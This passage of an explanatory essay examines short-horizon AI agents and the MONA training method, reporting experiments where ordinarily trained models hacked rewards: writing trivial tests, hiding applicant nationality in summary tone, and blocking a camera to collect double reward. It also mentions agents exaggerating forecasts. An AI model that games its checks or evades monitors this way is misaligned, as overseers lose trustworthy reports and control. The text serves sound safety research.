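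The permit agent is between these extremes. If its horizon is too short for it to build the service, it finishes 9,000 records instead of 10,200, a loss of about 12%. It can make the investment only once, so the loss doesn't compound.

### Upkeep, goodwill, learning and reserves

A myopic agent also neglects to maintain the income it already has. The upkeep in the earlier example costs 1 credit and preserves 0.2 credits of income a day. It takes more than six days to pay for itself, so an agent with a five-day horizon skips it unless it can sell the service. An owner may not notice for some time, because skipping upkeep makes the first few days look better.

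Goodwill takes even longer to pay off. In the earlier example, doing useful extra work for the manager costs 5 credits on day 0 and returns 1 credit a day from day 6. Over a ninety-day project, from day 0 to day 89, the work returns 84 credits, but only an agent with a horizon of more than 11 days counts enough of them to see a net gain.

An agent also learns less if it ignores the later benefits of what it learns. Suppose the permit agent finishes 100 records a day with its usual method. A new method would finish either 120 or 60, with equal probability. The average is 90, so an agent with a one-day horizon never tries it. An agent that looks further ahead can test the new method for a day and keep it only if it's faster. On average, the test day yields 10 fewer records, and each later day yields 10 more. Over ninety days the expected net gain is 880 records, and the test is worthwhile for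 any agent with a horizon longer than two days.

A reserve is useful when an allowance may not arrive. Suppose the agent that produces 20√x units from x credits can carry over unused credits. It has 100 credits today and a nine-in-ten chance of receiving another 100 tomorrow; otherwise it receives nothing. An agent that looks two days ahead should hold back about 16 credits. This raises expected output over the two days only from about 380 units to 385, but if the new credits don't arrive, the agent still produces about 79 units tomorrow, whereas a one-day agent produces none. The gain is much larger if running out of money ends the project, as it did for the lending company in EnterpriseArena.

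### Managers with a quarterly target

Evidence from companies suggests that people make similar sacrifices when others judge them on short-term results. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) draws on a survey of 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and on interviews with others. About a tenth of the people approached for the survey replied.

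The survey asked what a company might do if it seemed likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% of respondents agreed that it would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance. 55% said it would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value, and 39% said it would offer customers incentives to buy sooner. Only 8% said it would change accounting assumptions, such as those about pensions.

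Another question put a price on the target. A project returns 16%, the company's cost of capital is 12%, and analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share. The project would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Executives gave the probability that their company would take it:

| Earnings without the project | Earnings with the project | Average probability of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
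| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally profitable in every row, but the probability of taking it falls by 21 percentage points when doing so means missing the target. The share of executives who were certain that their company would take it fell from 45% to 18%. In the last row, the company will miss its target by 50 cents even if it refuses the project, yet executives were even less likely to expect it to go ahead. They may have thought that investors would punish every further cent of shortfall.

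The minority of executives who replied were answering hypothetical questions shortly after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and they may have found it easier to admit to cutting research than to adjusting the accounts. But Graham and colleagues point out that people rarely exaggerate how much value they destroy, so the true figures could be higher. In a later article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal claim that companies lose more value by trying to hit earnings targets than shareholders lost in recent high-profile frauds, though executives' answers about what they would do are a weak basis for such a total.

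The executives weren't necessarily myopic, since many said that missing a target would damage the share price and the company's credibility, and that giving up some long-term value was the lesser evil. A patient agent could reason the same way. If the permit agent's owner replaces any agent that finishes fewer than 90 records in a day, even an agent that gives full weight to day 90 has a reason not to spend five days on the service. Lengthening an agent's horizon therefore recovers little of the lost value if its owner still judges it daily.

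### Leaving the long view to an overseer

An owner might avoid the loss by keeping the agent myopic and having someone else look ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. They designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several actions that together earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want.

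The method works as follows:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a reply or making a purchase.
2. The agent receives any immediate reward for that step, r^I.
3. An overseer estimates how much the step improves the agent's future prospects, without waiting to see what happens, and gives an approval reward, r^A.
4. Training makes the step more or less likely according to r^I + r^A alone. Rewards from later steps have no effect on it.

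In ordinary reinforcement learning, a high reward at the end reinforces the earlier steps that led to it, whether or not anyone understood why they helped. Under MONA, later rewards don't reinforce earlier steps, so the agent learns to prepare for the future only in ways the overseer thinks useful.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval r^A equals the value of continuing with the best possible plan, the myopic agent also follows a best plan. An overseer who doesn't know that plan can instead base his approval on how well he would do himself, and the agent will then do at least as well as he would.

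The reinvesting agent can produce far more than an overseer who would never reinvest. With s days left, the overseer values a unit of capital at 0.2s, the output he would get from it. The agent compares this value with the 1 unit of output it could make now, so it reinvests until five days before the deadline. It makes 148 units, while the overseer would have made only 6. This result depends on the overseer valuing capital correctly. If he valued it at half the true figure, the agent would stop reinvesting ten days before the deadline and make about 109 units.

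### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. The first two settings each had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, and the program's score depended on how many it passed. The team had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The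 MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote programs that worked better.

Trivial tests can be correct, so it isn't obvious why MONA discouraged them. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the scoring model probably favoured thorough tests slightly, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team didn't run a version that scored correctness alone, so the result may depend on an overseer that scores a bad first step at least slightly lower than a good one.

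In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could score at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ordinarily trained model scored higher by describing English applicants in a more negative tone and then using the tone to decide. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

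The third setting was a small grid where the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both for twice the reward. Blocking the camera is an investment because the agent uses steps on it to earn more later. The fully myopic agent with good approval pushed in one box, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera.

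When the researchers removed the approval reward in this setting, agents with very short horizons failed to push in any box and needed a longer horizon to do the task. Agents also needed a longer horizon when approval was less accurate. Even with very noisy approval, there was a range of horizons long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to block the camera. This range grew when the agent had to move more boxes to block the camera. An owner could similarly give a capped agent enough foresight for its task but too little for unwanted investments, if the owner knew how long each took to produce a reward.

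How much performance a myopic agent gives up depends on how performance is measured. MONA lowered the measured score in all three settings, but the ordinary agents had raised theirs by cheating. None of the settings included a good plan that the overseer couldn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to lose such plans, and give the example of a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

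In a fourth setting, patience brought no benefit. Two agents competed in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns winning at low prices, each giving up one auction to gain in another. Agents trained over the whole series tried this but went back to bidding up to their limits, like the MONA agents. The team left the experiment out of its main results and attributed the outcome to the training setup.

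### Limits and later tests

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could still write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer, and a capped agent could still exaggerate a request for money. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge. They also acknowledge that a myopically trained agent might carry out a longer scheme by accident or for reasons unrelated to this training. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually still detect and correct reward hacking.

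The overseer must also avoid basing approval on actual outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, a separate, unchanging model made the decision, and approval for the agent's summary depended on that decision. The agent learned to influence the model through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. A follow-up post by the team, *MONA three month later*, extends the warning to very accurate forecasts, such as those of a prediction market, because these would also reward schemes that nobody had understood. For an owner who wants good investments, the most reliable way to value a service is to see what it earns, but basing approval on those earnings again gives the agent a reason to pursue them by any means.

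In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, an independent paper that has not been peer reviewed, Heath (2026) tested approval that a program had learned from examples, instead of the ideal approval that the original team had computed. In the original team's published results from neural-network agents, which Heath used for comparison, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task properly in 99.9%. With the best learned approval, Heath's agent also never cheated, but it did the task properly in only 11.9% of cases.

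Heath attributes the failures mainly to a lack of training, since he trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The result therefore doesn't show that learned approval lowers performance by 88 percentage points. The short training also makes the absence of cheating weak evidence of safety. Cheating requires blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes, which is harder than pushing in one, so an agent that can rarely do the task would rarely manage to cheat.

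These experiments also don't cover the capped agent's situation. The language models' tasks had only two steps, and the longer task was a grid with approval computed from a known solution. Nobody had to judge whether five days of work on a paid service would pay off over the following 85 days.

### When the owner decides what to build

An owner can get much of the same benefit without special training by making the investment decisions himself. He gives the permit agent one-day tasks and scores each day's work. If he wants the service, he assigns the agent to build it for five days. The agent doesn't have to care about later income, and the catalogue still gains 1,200 records.

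The first loss comes from delay. If the owner takes three days to decide, the permit agent loses three days of extra income, or 60 of those 1,200 records. The reinvesting agent loses proportionally far more because its returns compound. If it only produces during the first three days and then follows the best plan, it makes about 82 units instead of 148. Repeated reviews can cause even larger losses. If the agent can reinvest its yield only when the owner approves, it makes about 95 units with a review every day and 32 with a review every five days. An owner can therefore decide on a few large projects without losing much output, but not on a stream of small investments that build on one another.

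MONA avoids this delay because the overseer gives his approval during training and the agent then acts without asking. However, the agent has to apply the overseer's past judgements to opportunities he never saw. An owner who decides each case himself is slower but can consider new facts, such as a competitor's free service. He could also set a standing rule, for example that the agent may spend up to 10 credits on anything a named supplier guarantees to refund if it doesn't work. Such a rule is fast, but it covers only investments he could describe in advance.

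The second drawback is that the owner has to recognise a good plan. If the agent finds an unusual use for the permit data and he can't tell whether anyone would pay for it, he will probably refuse. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer can approve more plans by delegating the judgement to a stronger forecaster, such as a research team, but he then has to trust the forecaster. The owner could also run a small trial. If he lets the agent spend half a day offering the service to ten builders, he gives up 50 records and learns something about demand. But some investments, such as building a reputation, can't be tested in half a day.

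A myopic agent also has little reason to look for investments. If the owner scores only finished records, the agent won't spend an hour working out what builders would pay for, and the owner will have only his own ideas to consider. If he rewards proposals, he gets more of them but also the exaggerated forecasts described earlier. He could give every proposal the same reward, regardless of its forecast, and have someone else estimate the returns. The agent would then gain nothing by exaggerating, but it would also have no reason to propose its best idea.
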